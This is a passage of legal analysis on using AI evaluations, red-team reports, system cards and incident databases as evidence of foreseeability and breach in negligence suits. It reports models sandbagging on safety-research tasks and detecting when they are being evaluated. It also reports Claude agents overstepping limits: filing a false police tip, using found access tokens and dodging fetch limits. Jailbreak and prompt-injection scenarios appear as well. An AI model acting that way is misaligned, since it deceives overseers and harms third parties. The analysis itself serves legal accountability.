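The developer in the pharmacy example had described the exact mistake that led to the child's overdose, which helps the mother's case. Published test results are seldom so specific. A developer might report that its model can break into a test network, that it answers 2% of a set of harmful requests, or that its filters withstood attacks by experts for six hours. Each result helps a plaintiff prove something different. A plaintiff who relies on the wrong result may show that a company foresaw a danger but not that it should have acted on it.

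### What each kind of test proves

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. If a model can work out a lethal dose of a common medicine, its developer can foresee that kind of harm. But the evaluation doesn't measure how often the model would suggest such a dose to someone who only asked about a headache.

A propensity evaluation measures how a model tends to behave in conditions like ordinary use. Researchers might send it 10,000 typical questions about medicines and count the dangerous answers. The count helps a jury estimate the likelihood of harm, the P in the Hand formula, but harm will be less frequent than dangerous answers because many people who receive one will check it or ignore it.

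A red-team report showing that a safeguard fails under attack is, on its own, weak evidence of carelessness. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in every system it tested. The effort an attack requires is stronger evidence. Between two models released six months apart, the time the Institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological questions rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. If one company's filters fail in ten minutes and a competitor's last seven hours, the plaintiff has good evidence that a better precaution was available.

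An uplift study measures how much a model adds to what people could already do, so it bears on causation as well as likelihood. Suppose 10 of 100 novices complete a dangerous laboratory task with only an internet connection, and 12 of 100 complete it when they also have the model. Of every 12 people who succeed with the model, ten would probably have succeeded anyway, so the chance that a particular attacker needed it is about 17%. If 40 succeed with the model, that chance is 75%. A plaintiff must prove causation on the balance of probabilities, so without other evidence about the attacker, the model would have to more than double the success rate. A federal appeals court applied the same reasoning in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), where the plaintiffs could not show that a morning-sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

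One set of tests can sometimes prove both the danger and the remedy. In *Grimshaw*, the Pinto case, Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank leaked in rear impacts at about 20 miles an hour. Ford had also tested modified cars, including some with a rubber bladder inside the tank, and these passed. An AI developer would be in a similar position if its engineers tried a safeguard, found that it worked and left it out.

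Even strong proof of foresight does not create a duty. Apple foresaw that people would make video calls while driving and sought a patent on a way to prevent it, yet it still won *Modisette*.

### A health chatbot and a published guessing rate

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures how often they guess when they do not know something. In its AA-Omniscience test, models answer factual questions from memory on subjects that include health and law. The firm then calculates the share of the questions a model did not answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) puts that share at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4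 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Suppose a health insurer is choosing a model for a chatbot that will answer members' questions about symptoms and treatments. It can foresee false answers whichever of these models it picks, since even Argon sometimes guesses. It can also foresee that members may be harmed by relying on those answers. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a suit by a pastor who alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. A court would therefore have little to decide about foreseeability, and the parties would argue about breach.

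Suppose, using invented figures, that an insurer's members ask a million questions a year and that every model lacks the answer to 50,000 of them. A model that guesses on 59% of those gives 29,500 wrong answers, while one that guesses on 4% gives 2,000. If one wrong answer in 20,000 leads to an injury costing $1 million, the model that guesses less prevents about $1.4 million of loss a year. It might cost $300,000 more to install and run, and its 27,500 additional "I don't know" replies would cost $55,000 at $2 each. On these figures the insurer would be careless to choose the model that guesses more. If only one wrong answer in 100,000 caused such an injury, the saving would fall to $275,000, less than the $355,000 in added costs, and the insurer could reasonably choose either.

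The insurer cannot choose between the models from the published percentages alone, because they leave out how much each model knows. A model that lacks the answer to 5% of the insurer's questions and guesses on 59% of those is wrong about 3% of the time. One that lacks the answer to 30% and guesses on 11% of those is wrong slightly more often, at 3.3%, and is far less useful. If the insurer has the chatbot answer only from a library of reviewed leaflets, a test of memory is also a poor guide to how it would behave.

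So a jury should not treat the choice of a model with a high guessing rate as a breach in itself, but it could fairly find one if the insurer never looked at such figures, never tried the model on its members' questions, and added nothing to catch wrong answers. An insurer that chose its model before anyone had published a rate for it should reconsider its choice once the figure is easy to find.

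A model's good scores also may not show how well people will do when they use it. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI on 1 June, the state cites a study by Bean and colleagues (2026) of people who used chatbots to assess medical scenarios. According to the state, AI misdiagnosed them as often as they would have misdiagnosed themselves. The study also found that the models, working alone, identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group without them. Two users described symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, and the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. An insurer that relied on a model's high marks in medical examinations would therefore have learned little about how its members would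 fare.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because of a leap in its ability to hack. Those organisations were to use it to secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

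The difference between finding an unknown flaw in software and building an attack on a known one could decide a lawsuit. Suppose a developer releases a model with Mythos Preview's abilities to everyone, and a criminal uses it to attack a hospital through a flaw that the software's maker announced three weeks earlier and the hospital has not yet repaired. The public evidence is strongest for this danger, in which a model turns a known flaw into a working attack before a slow organisation can react. If the criminal had instead used the model to find an unknown flaw, the developer could cite Epoch AI's doubts about whether such models help much with that.

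Those doubts would carry limited weight if the developer's own tests gave evidence against them. Epoch AI had only the public evidence, whereas a developer has its complete results and transcripts, and a court would judge what a reasonable company with that information would have expected. The hospital could also cite the developer's announcement of a large gain in hacking ability. The developer might answer that companies exaggerate in announcements, but a jury is unlikely to accept that excuse.

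The hospital would still have to prove causation. A score on a hacking test measures the model's capability, but a skilled criminal might have built the same attack unaided within a day. An unskilled one probably could not have, so how much the model helped depends on who the attacker was. That help also shrinks with time. If the model was seven months ahead of the trend, a developer that waited seven months before a general release would have added much less to what criminals could get elsewhere.

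Anthropic's restricted release is also evidence that such a precaution is practical, at least for a time. It would not prove that every developer must do the same, because defenders also lose out when they cannot use the model. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. If someone misused a model released this way, its underlying ability would matter less than how often the safeguards caught requests like the attacker's. The plaintiff would need red-team results to show that.

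### A published jailbreak

Suppose a company runs a homework helper for four million secondary-school pupils on a model it buys from a developer. In March 2026 a researcher publishes a way of wording requests that gets past the model's filters on self-harm and weapons about 80% of the time. She had told the developer about it two months earlier.

Before March, the company knew only that people can jailbreak any chatbot. Once the method is public, a pupil can copy it from a video. If one in 100,000 of the 4 million pupils could have worked it out alone, that is 40 pupils, but if one in 2,000 copies it, that is 2,000. Publication therefore gives the company notice that misuse is more likely, as well as that the weakness exists. The company can check the answers with a separate filter, press the developer to fix the model, or switch off open conversation for a few days. Testing the published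 wording on its own chatbot would take an afternoon. The developer is in a worse position because it had actual knowledge in January and could fix the model itself.

How much the report helps an injured person depends on what happened in the conversation. If a pupil asked a plain question and received a dangerous answer, the published jailbreak is nearly irrelevant, because it proves only that the safeguards failed under attack. The family would need a test of how often the model gives dangerous answers to ordinary questions. If the pupil copied the jailbreak's wording, the company will argue that he deliberately defeated its safeguards. That argument is reasonable for an adult who wanted to build a weapon, but much weaker for a distressed 14-year-old, because a large part of the filter's purpose is to withstand such a pupil's attempts to get round it.

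### How plaintiffs use testing documents

The most common allegation about testing concerns GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used. According to Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, Sam Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would unveil a new model on 14 May, and moved GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May. The Raines allege, citing press reports, that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. They quote an employee who said colleagues had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe.

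The Florida Attorney General repeats these allegations, sometimes almost word for word. The state pleads inadequate testing as negligence and Altman's decision to push ahead as gross negligence. It also alleges that OpenAI deceived consumers by claiming to test adequately. Under the Florida statute, a company acts wilfully if it knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, and each wilful violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* for Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt in March 2025, also includes the one-week allegation. According to Bernard and Hendrix's summary of their complaints, the eight states that sued in October accuse OpenAI of rushing from one release to the next with too little testing. OpenAI told *The Washington Post* in 2024 that it had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful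 for its teams.

Rushed testing alone is not enough to win a negligence case in California. In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), a suit over breast implants, a state appeal court refused to recognise an independent duty to carry out long-term tests when nobody knew what they would have found. Plaintiffs do better when they can show what testing would have found. In *West v. Johnson & Johnson* (1985), another California appeal court upheld a verdict for a woman who had developed toxic shock syndrome from tampons before doctors had connected the two, because there was evidence that proper testing would have revealed the danger.

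The Raines therefore need to prove what a longer evaluation of GPT-4o would have found. Their complaint points to OpenAI's preparedness team, whose members reportedly called the process "squeezed". But that team assesses catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and another three months of its testing might have revealed nothing about the risks to a lonely teenager.

The Raines' better evidence is the system card for GPT-5, which OpenAI published on 7 August 2025. It reports that GPT-4o scored 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions on single-message tests, but 73.5% on a test of longer conversations. The Raines infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single messages, although it designed the model for long exchanges. If so, a test using longer conversations would have exposed the weakness, and OpenAI later showed that it could run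 one.

OpenAI explained in a later addendum to the card that it had built the harder test around conversations its existing models were handling badly, so the error rates did not represent average use. That is a fair objection to treating 26.5% as the share of real conversations that went wrong, but a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI should have looked for such conversations earlier. OpenAI can also point out that it published the card four months after Adam died, so the card cannot have given the company notice in April 2025. The Raines can use the card only as evidence of what OpenAI would have found if it had looked.

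GPT-4o's system card avoids that difficulty, because OpenAI published it in August 2024, a month before Adam began using ChatGPT regularly. In it, OpenAI reported that early testers had used language suggesting that they were forming a bond with the model, and said that emotional reliance needed further study. Although the passage does not mention suicide or teenagers, it gave OpenAI notice, from its own tests, of the kind of attachment on which the Raines base much of their case.

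The Florida Attorney General relies on an older document, the GPT-4 technical report of 2023, in which OpenAI wrote that the model might respond to unsafe requests with "advice on committing crimes". The state argues that the company has therefore known since 2023 that ChatGPT advises people on how to commit dangerous acts. This overstates the passage, which describes something that could happen. OpenAI noted in the next sentence that the model might also refuse harmless requests, and went on to describe how it was trying to reduce both faults. The report is good evidence that OpenAI foresaw the general kind of harm, which it could hardly deny, but it does not show how often the harm would occur in 2026.

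Florida also cites tests by outsiders. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers and found that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then detailed, personalised plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury. The state also says that, in a study by the psychiatrist Andrew Clark, chatbots supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month 90% of the time. Clark had put a handful of such proposals to ten chatbots, so the figure means that nine of the ten supported this one, and a jury could not infer from it how often ChatGPT would have done so.

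As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided what an evaluation, a red-team report or a system card proves about a chatbot company's foresight. A September order in Florida's case was about which court should hear it (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The federal ruling connected with the killing of Suzanne Adams was also procedural (Courthouse News). *Garcia* comes closest, but the judge there was considering allegations that the plaintiff did not yet have to prove.

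### The defence view

Deployers have two general objections to this kind of evidence. The first is that test conditions differ from ordinary use. Red-teamers spend hours trying to cause a failure, and evaluators choose difficult cases because they would learn nothing from easy ones. A jury that hears about a 26.5% failure rate may think that about a quarter of all conversations go wrong.

The objection is sound whenever a plaintiff offers a test result as an estimate of real harm, but it gives no general reason to expect real use to be safer than the tests. In Bean and colleagues' study, people using the models did far worse than the models did alone. The sensible response is to ask how the test conditions differed from the injured person's situation, and whether those differences made harm more or less likely. A company that holds millions of real conversations is also well placed to give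 the jury a better estimate, and its failure to do so may count against it.

The other objection is that developers now publish long lists of risks, from cyberattacks to loneliness. If every listed risk counts as foreseen, everything a chatbot does is foreseeable, and the foreseeability requirement no longer protects any defendant.

This objection is right about generic lists, but it matters less than it seems. A list can prove only that a company foresaw a kind of harm. The plaintiff must still show that the harm was likely enough, or cheap enough to prevent, that a reasonable company would have acted. A rate measured for a named model, under conditions like the plaintiff's, is specific enough in a way that a system card's mention of possible misuse is not, and the company that measured it can hardly call the result a surprise.

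### When the test finds nothing

A deployer may instead point to an evaluation that found no problems. This is good evidence of care if the test conditions resembled those in which the injury happened, but it is weaker evidence that nobody could have foreseen the injury.

If testers hold 1,000 conversations and see no dangerous answers, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. A service with 50 million similar conversations a year could still produce up to about 150,000 dangerous answers. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the testers would need about three million conversations without a dangerous answer.

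Models may also behave differently when tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, against 0.92 for the researchers' human baseline. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) that in about 13% of transcripts from one automated set of safety checks, the model said it suspected it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to that suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Bengio and colleagues concluded in 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, which had made reliable testing before release harder.

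A test can also fail to reveal an ability that the model has. Boyi Wei of Princeton and colleagues found in 2025 that an attacker with only eight hours on a specialised chip could improve a hacking agent's results on one benchmark by more than 40%. A developer that tested only the unimproved agent would have underestimated the danger. A model may even underperform deliberately. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues at the AI Security Institute had one team train models to do this on certain tests, and a second team could not reliably identify them. Further training on a single correct example recovered the hidden performance. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items on matched coding tasks when the work looked like safety research, and about 16% when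 it looked like work on capabilities. The company had not trained the model to do this, and its monitors mostly missed it.

These findings are public, so a developer of advanced models should know that a clean result may mislead. It would struggle to defend a release based on a single round of short prompts. It has a good defence if it used the best methods available, including attempts to draw out hidden abilities and tests in realistic settings, and still found nothing. It would then be in much the same position as the anaesthetist in *Roe*.

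A downstream deployer can usually rely on the developer's clean test result, but only for the conditions tested. A shop whose chatbot answers one question at a time could reasonably have relied on GPT-4o's perfect score on single messages. A company building a companion for lonely people would have had little reason to rely on that score, because it could foresee that its users would talk for hours.

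A clean result can also help a defendant if it comes after the accident. If OpenAI's experts ran the tests that the company allegedly skipped, using long conversations like Adam Raine's, and the model responded safely, the haste in 2024 would have made no difference to what the company knew. The 73.5% score suggests that they would not get that result. Both sides could test the right model only if OpenAI kept the version of GPT-4o that Adam used, because the company changed the model several times before removing it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

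## Incident records as notice

A company may have been able to learn from news reports about a failure that its own tests missed. Reports of actual harm avoid the usual objection to test results, that laboratory conditions differ from ordinary use. They have other faults, mostly because journalists wrote them and nobody knows what share of incidents they cover.

### What the records contain

The AI Incident Database grew out of work that its founder, Sean McGregor, began in 2018. Anyone can send it a link to a news story or other published account. Human editors decide whether it describes an alleged harm or near-harm in which an AI system played a part, and group all reports of the same event under one incident number. Incident numbers had passed 1,200 by autumn 2025. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 new incidents for 2024, 56% more than in 2023.

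The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that scans news from around the world, uses AI to pick out the relevant stories, and groups them into events. It lists several hundred events a month, many of which a human editor might reject, and includes hazards that have not yet hurt anyone.

MITRE ATLAS is narrower, covering attacks on AI systems themselves. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, catalogues the techniques attackers use and illustrates them with a few dozen case studies, some contributed by companies and researchers. One describes criminals who fooled a Chinese tax authority's facial recognition with manipulated videos and issued false invoices worth $77 million. Others describe researchers' demonstrations, which harmed nobody.

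These records don't show how often people use a system without harm, so ten entries about one chatbot could mean one incident in a billion conversations or one in a thousand. A death linked to ChatGPT will also make news in dozens of countries, while reporters may never hear about a wrong answer from a small hospital's chatbot. An entry about a lawsuit usually repeats the plaintiff's allegations, so it can't establish that the AI caused the injury.

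In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that he had hoped companies and governments would collect and share their own incident records, but after eight years this has not happened in the way he wanted. Companies understand their failures best but mostly record them as complaints, bug reports and flagged flaws, partly because they fear lawsuits. Governments collect reports of air accidents and bad reactions to drugs, but McGregor notes that the EU AI Act and a California statute, SB 53, require companies to report only the most serious AI incidents to the authorities. The database's editors also keep revising their criteria, which makes it hard to compare counts across years.

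The public records are therefore useful mainly to prove that information about a danger was available on a certain date. The best evidence of what a deployer actually knew is usually in its own complaint files, which a plaintiff can demand once a lawsuit has begun.

### Similar accidents in American courts

American judges let a plaintiff tell the jury about earlier accidents only if they were substantially similar to hers. Otherwise jurors might blame a product for failures that had nothing to do with the injury.

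How similar earlier accidents must be to the plaintiff's depends on what the plaintiff wants to prove. In *Wheeler v. John Deere* (1988), a suit over an injury from a combine harvester, a federal appeals court explained that accidents offered to prove a machine dangerous must be highly similar, because the jury must decide whether the machine is dangerous. In *Jackson v. Firestone* (1986), a suit over a truck wheel whose rim flew apart, another appeals court held that judges should relax this requirement when the earlier accidents serve only to prove that the manufacturer knew of a danger.

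Suppose a pharmacy chatbot confused pounds with kilograms and recommended too large a dose for a toddler. To prove that the model was defective, the child's mother would want earlier cases in which the same version made the same mistake. To prove notice, she could probably use a complaint that the previous version misread an adult's weight in stones, because a careful company would then have checked how the chatbot handled units. A complaint that the chatbot was rude, or one that arrived after the overdose, would not help her prove notice.

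The AI Incident Database's "variant" category comes close to the stricter standard. It covers events that have the same causes as a known incident, produce similar harm and involve the same system. A plaintiff who can find only looser matches may still be able to use them to show notice.

Defendants sometimes argue that a lack of earlier accidents proves they had no reason to expect harm. This argument is persuasive for a combine harvester, because serious injuries are usually reported, but weaker for a chatbot, because many people who receive bad advice never find out that it was bad.

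### Four tests for a foreseeable crime

Courts have considered earlier incidents most carefully in suits by customers attacked by criminals on business premises. In July 1995 Shirley Posecai was loading her car outside a Sam's Club store in Kenner, Louisiana, when a man hiding under it robbed her at gunpoint of jewellery worth almost $19,000. In *Posecai v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc* (1999), the Supreme Court of Louisiana compared four ways of deciding whether a business should have foreseen such a crime.

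We can apply the tests to an invented case. A home-care company builds an agent on another company's model. The agent reads the company's email, arranges visits and sends carers the codes to clients' key safes. A burglar sends an email with hidden text that leads the agent to treat him as a new carer. It sends him an 84-year-old woman's code, and he breaks her hip while robbing her. Eight months earlier, the agent had emailed another client's address to a stranger, who did nothing with it.

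Under the specific harm rule, a business owes protection only if it knows that a particular attack is about to happen. The woman would lose because nobody at the company had heard of the burglar. Courts have largely abandoned this rule as too restrictive.

The prior similar incidents test requires earlier crimes on or near the premises, and judges consider how recent, frequent and similar they were. A strict judge would require an earlier burglary, while a more lenient one would accept the leaked address, since the agent had already given a stranger private information. The Louisiana judges thought this variation in results made the test arbitrary.

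Under the totality of the circumstances test, the most common of the four in 1999, earlier incidents are important, but courts also consider the place and the nature of the business. A judge could consider that the agent read messages from strangers and held the keys to frail people's homes. The company should also have known that hidden instructions can mislead agents, because OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the problem in December 2025. The woman would probably establish a duty.

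Louisiana chose the fourth test, which balances the foreseeability and gravity of the harm against the burden of preventing it. A business must provide security guards only if crime is highly foreseeable, and it rarely is without earlier crimes on the premises. When crime is less foreseeable, the business may still have to improve its lighting or trim its shrubbery. For the home-care company, having an employee read every email before the agent does would be comparable to hiring guards, while having a manager approve each new person before the agent sends them a code would be comparable to improving the lighting. If the company takes on 200 carers a year and each approval takes two minutes, the manager would spend less than seven hours a year on approvals. The woman should be able to establish that the company had a duty to take at least that precaution.

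The plaintiff in Posecai lost under the balancing test. Thirteen neighbouring businesses had suffered 83 robberies and similar offences in six and a half years, but Sam's Club had suffered three, only one of them like hers. The court stressed how many customers had used the car park safely, and held that the store did not owe her even the cheaper precautions. A defendant cannot make that argument from an incident database without a comparable count of safe uses, which a deployer can get by keeping good records of its own traffic.

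The home-care company will cite *Posecai*, but its position is worse than that of Sam's Club, which only failed to stop a robber. The company's own agent handed over the code, like the locksmith who gives a stranger a customer's keys. A court should apply the ordinary foreseeability test to that act and use the four tests, if at all, for the claim that the company lacked additional security.

### The first victim

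In *Isaacs v. Huntington Memorial Hospital* (1985), a suit by a doctor who was shot in a hospital car park, California's Supreme Court rejected a rule that made foreseeability depend on earlier incidents. Under that rule, the court wrote, "the first victim always loses", and a landowner has less reason to act until somebody has been hurt. The court instead adopted the totality test, which considers all the circumstances.

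Eight years later, in *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center*, the same court moved to the balancing test because the totality test seemed unfair to businesses. Tennessee's Supreme Court similarly worried that it would make every shop in a rough area responsible for protecting its customers.

The totality test fully answers the criticism, since the first victim can rely on anything else that made the danger apparent. The balancing test does so only for cheap precautions, and judges applying it give earlier incidents the most weight, although the Fifth Circuit (2017), applying *Posecai*, noted that they should consider other factors too.

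The criticism has more force for AI than for car parks. A car park changes little over the decades, so its history stays relevant. AI companies replace their models every few months. If a court counted only incidents with the same model, earlier incidents would stop counting at each release, and someone else would have to be harmed before the company had notice. A better rule would count earlier incidents whenever the new model still has the feature that caused the harm. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can send out door codes is dangerous in the same way whichever model runs it.

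### Another company's incident

The same reasoning applies when the earlier incident happened at another company. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on the app Chai. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death, which received worldwide coverage and an entry in the AI Incident Database. Adam Raine died in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT.

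OpenAI did not build either of the other chatbots, and it can argue that role-play with invented characters differs from using a general assistant. Its stronger argument is that the two stories alleged causation but did not prove it. Even so, they gave any company whose chatbot held long, emotional conversations with the public a reason to check how its own system treated a suicidal user. They would not help the Raines prove that GPT-4o was defective, because that requires evidence about GPT-4o itself.

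In *Posecai*, Justice Lemmon, who agreed with the result, considered a similar combination of general and local information. A 1994 Wal-Mart survey had found that most crimes against the company's customers and employees across the country took place in car parks. He thought that this finding, together with the store's neighbourhood, gave the company cause for concern. But he also thought it had acted reasonably in not posting outdoor guards in daylight, because the store's own crime record was almost clean.

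A deployer can also treat incident reports from elsewhere as a reason to examine its own logs and test its own system for the same failure.

Evidence that several companies' models fail in the same way gives deployers stronger notice of the risk. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reached real-world systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or other credentials. A company using another developer's model could therefore hardly assume that its agent would not do the same.

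### Claude on real websites

On 9 October 2026 the developer Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which lists similar behaviour by its Claude models, this time outside security tests. It groups the cases into four kinds: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting round a restriction to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool that fetches web pages.

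In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal details and making destructive submissions, but had not ruled out filling in and sending forms. On 18 July the model reached a police web page about an unsolved murder and used the tip form to claim that it remembered seeing someone matching the description nearby, though the page contained no description.

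Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable" and found that the website had marked the tip as spam and that nobody had forwarded it to them.

In two other cases, Claude found access tokens, which work like passwords, on public government pages and used them to query the systems behind those pages. In one of these, Claude was working on a researcher's ordinary statistics project and obtained data without paying the agency's fee. Anthropic calls most of these cases persistence, meaning Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop.

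Anthropic judged that the incidents had minimal real-world impact. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company did not say how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it had reviewed. A plaintiff can therefore use the cases to prove that agents sometimes behave this way, but not how often they do.

Since October, a company that runs web-browsing agents on any model should anticipate that an agent may send false information to strangers, use credentials it finds, and try to get around barriers. It should also expect a list of forbidden actions to have gaps. Anthropic's list covered purchases and log-ins but not forms. Like a ban in a usage policy, the list also suggests that Anthropic foresaw the general danger.

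Suppose another company's agent sends the police a believable but false tip about a real man, and officers injure him during the arrest. A court that asked whether this kind of harm was foreseeable would probably reject the company's argument that nobody could have predicted the chain of events, because an agent that invents a witness statement about a murder can obviously get an innocent person arrested. The man would still have to prove that the company failed to take a worthwhile precaution.

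One possible precaution is to have a person approve forms before the agent submits them. If the agent submits 50,000 forms a year and each check takes 30 seconds, checking them all would take about 417 hours. If only 2% go to police forces, courts, hospitals and similar bodies, checking those would take about eight hours. The company could also review the agent's logs every week, which would not have prevented the false tip but could have led it to warn the police within days. Anthropic went further and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring worked. A company that sells a browsing agent cannot do that for long without withdrawing the product.

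### Official warnings

A public agency's warning is usually stronger notice than a news story. The agency has often investigated the danger itself, publishes the warning free to everyone at risk, and tends to include advice on what to do. In civil cases, US federal courts can also admit factual findings from an official investigation as proof that they are true, unless the other side shows that they are untrustworthy. In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), the Supreme Court applied this rule to the conclusions of a Navy report on a plane crash. A newspaper article can normally be used only to prove notice.

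Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the FBI both issued warnings about AI-assisted hacking in late 2026, and the dates could matter in a lawsuit. In September officials had not yet seen a rise in cyberattacks to match the growing abilities of AI. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, was still warning of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency was seeing a rise, which it dated from September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

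The FBI followed on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which described largely automated campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical services around the world. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order directs the bureau to write it in place of "artificial intelligence", as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

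A hospital hacked in mid-October could fairly say that officials had not yet reported an increase in AI-assisted attacks, but by December that was no longer true. Even in October, the hospital would have had trouble excusing leaving an old weakness open, because the NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting nothing new.

The FBI also warned that outsiders can hide instructions in emails, invoices and customer tickets to trick an organisation's own AI tools. It advised that any internal system that reads such material must be unable to make payments, change records or alter settings without human approval. This advice is specific enough to support a claim of breach. If a company lets its agent pay emailed invoices without approval, and a forged invoice empties a client's account in January, the client's lawyer will show the jury that advice. The company would need a good reason for ignoring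 it, such as another safeguard that worked as well.

Not every official statement deserves the same weight. Horne told organisations to expect more attacks but not which precaution they lacked, and a court should treat that forecast much like a police statement that burglary is increasing. The FBI's list of more than a hundred internet addresses linked to the attacks is specific but will soon be out of date, and the bureau warned that innocent users may later have the same addresses.

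The NCSC found that the attackers used familiar methods, which may help the developer of whatever model they used. The agency said the tools gave typical attackers more speed and persistence at lower cost, but no capability they could not already get. If so, a victim suing the developer will find it hard to prove causation, except perhaps where only a machine could have tried so many passwords before the victim's staff noticed.

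## Whether liability for known risks discourages testing and publishing

A company that describes a danger in its own product gives future plaintiffs evidence against it, a risk the FBI does not take when it warns the public about criminals who use AI. Some lawyers and researchers therefore worry that negligence law makes companies less open and the public less safe. They argue that publishing a risk proves the company foresaw it, which raises what the company can expect to pay in lawsuits, so companies will test less, write less down or publish less.

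*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that developers in safety-critical fields have a perverse incentive to suppress documentation of dangers unless the law requires that documentation and outsiders can check it. It quotes a guide on the legal information website FindLaw about writing corporate documents that keep litigation risk low. The guide's cautionary example is an engineer who emails his supervisor about a potential liability he noticed in a design.

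### What a test report adds to the evidence

A plaintiff can use a company's own safety reports against it, and Mukherjee and Chang argue that a company with safety logs and risk assessments has a duty to act on them. If courts applied this duty without considering what the logs contained, a company might reduce its legal risk by keeping none. Courts would do better to ask whether a reasonable company would have acted on the specific log entry at issue.

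A report adds little when the danger is common knowledge. It matters more when it describes a fault that outsiders would not have guessed or measures how often a known fault occurs.

Knowing about a risk increases a company's liability mainly when the company does nothing about it. Suppose a company's test report shows that its tutoring chatbot gives dangerous dieting advice in one of every 200 long conversations. If the company fixes the fault, the report helps to prove that the company took care. If it ignores the fault, the report may persuade a jury to award punitive damages as well as compensation, as Ford's records did in the Pinto case.

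Keeping the report secret protects the company less than one might expect. A plaintiff who sues can demand it, whereas a company that never ran the test has no results to hand over. Judges can also impose heavy sanctions on a company that destroys evidence once it expects a lawsuit. Secrecy is more useful if it stops people from suing or from proving their case. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) finds that AI cases often end in settlement or dismissal because the decisive facts are inside proprietary models, platform logs and protected databases. Companies resist disclosure by arguing that the material would prove little or cost too much to produce.

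### A company deciding whether to test

In a hypothetical example, a company is about to release a chatbot that has a 20% chance of containing a hidden fault, which would cause $50 million of injuries. A test that always finds the fault costs $1 million. Repairing it costs $5 million and prevents all the injuries.

Without the test, the expected loss is 20% of $50 million, or $10 million. With it, the expected cost is $2 million, which is $1 million for the test plus a 20% chance of a $5 million repair. The company should test, but whether it will depends on the liability rule.

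| Rule | Company's expected cost without the test | Company's expected cost with the test | Does it test? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liable only for risks it knew about | $0 | $2 million | No |
| Liable for risks it should have known about | $10 million | $2 million | Yes |
| Strict liability | $10 million | $2 million | Yes |

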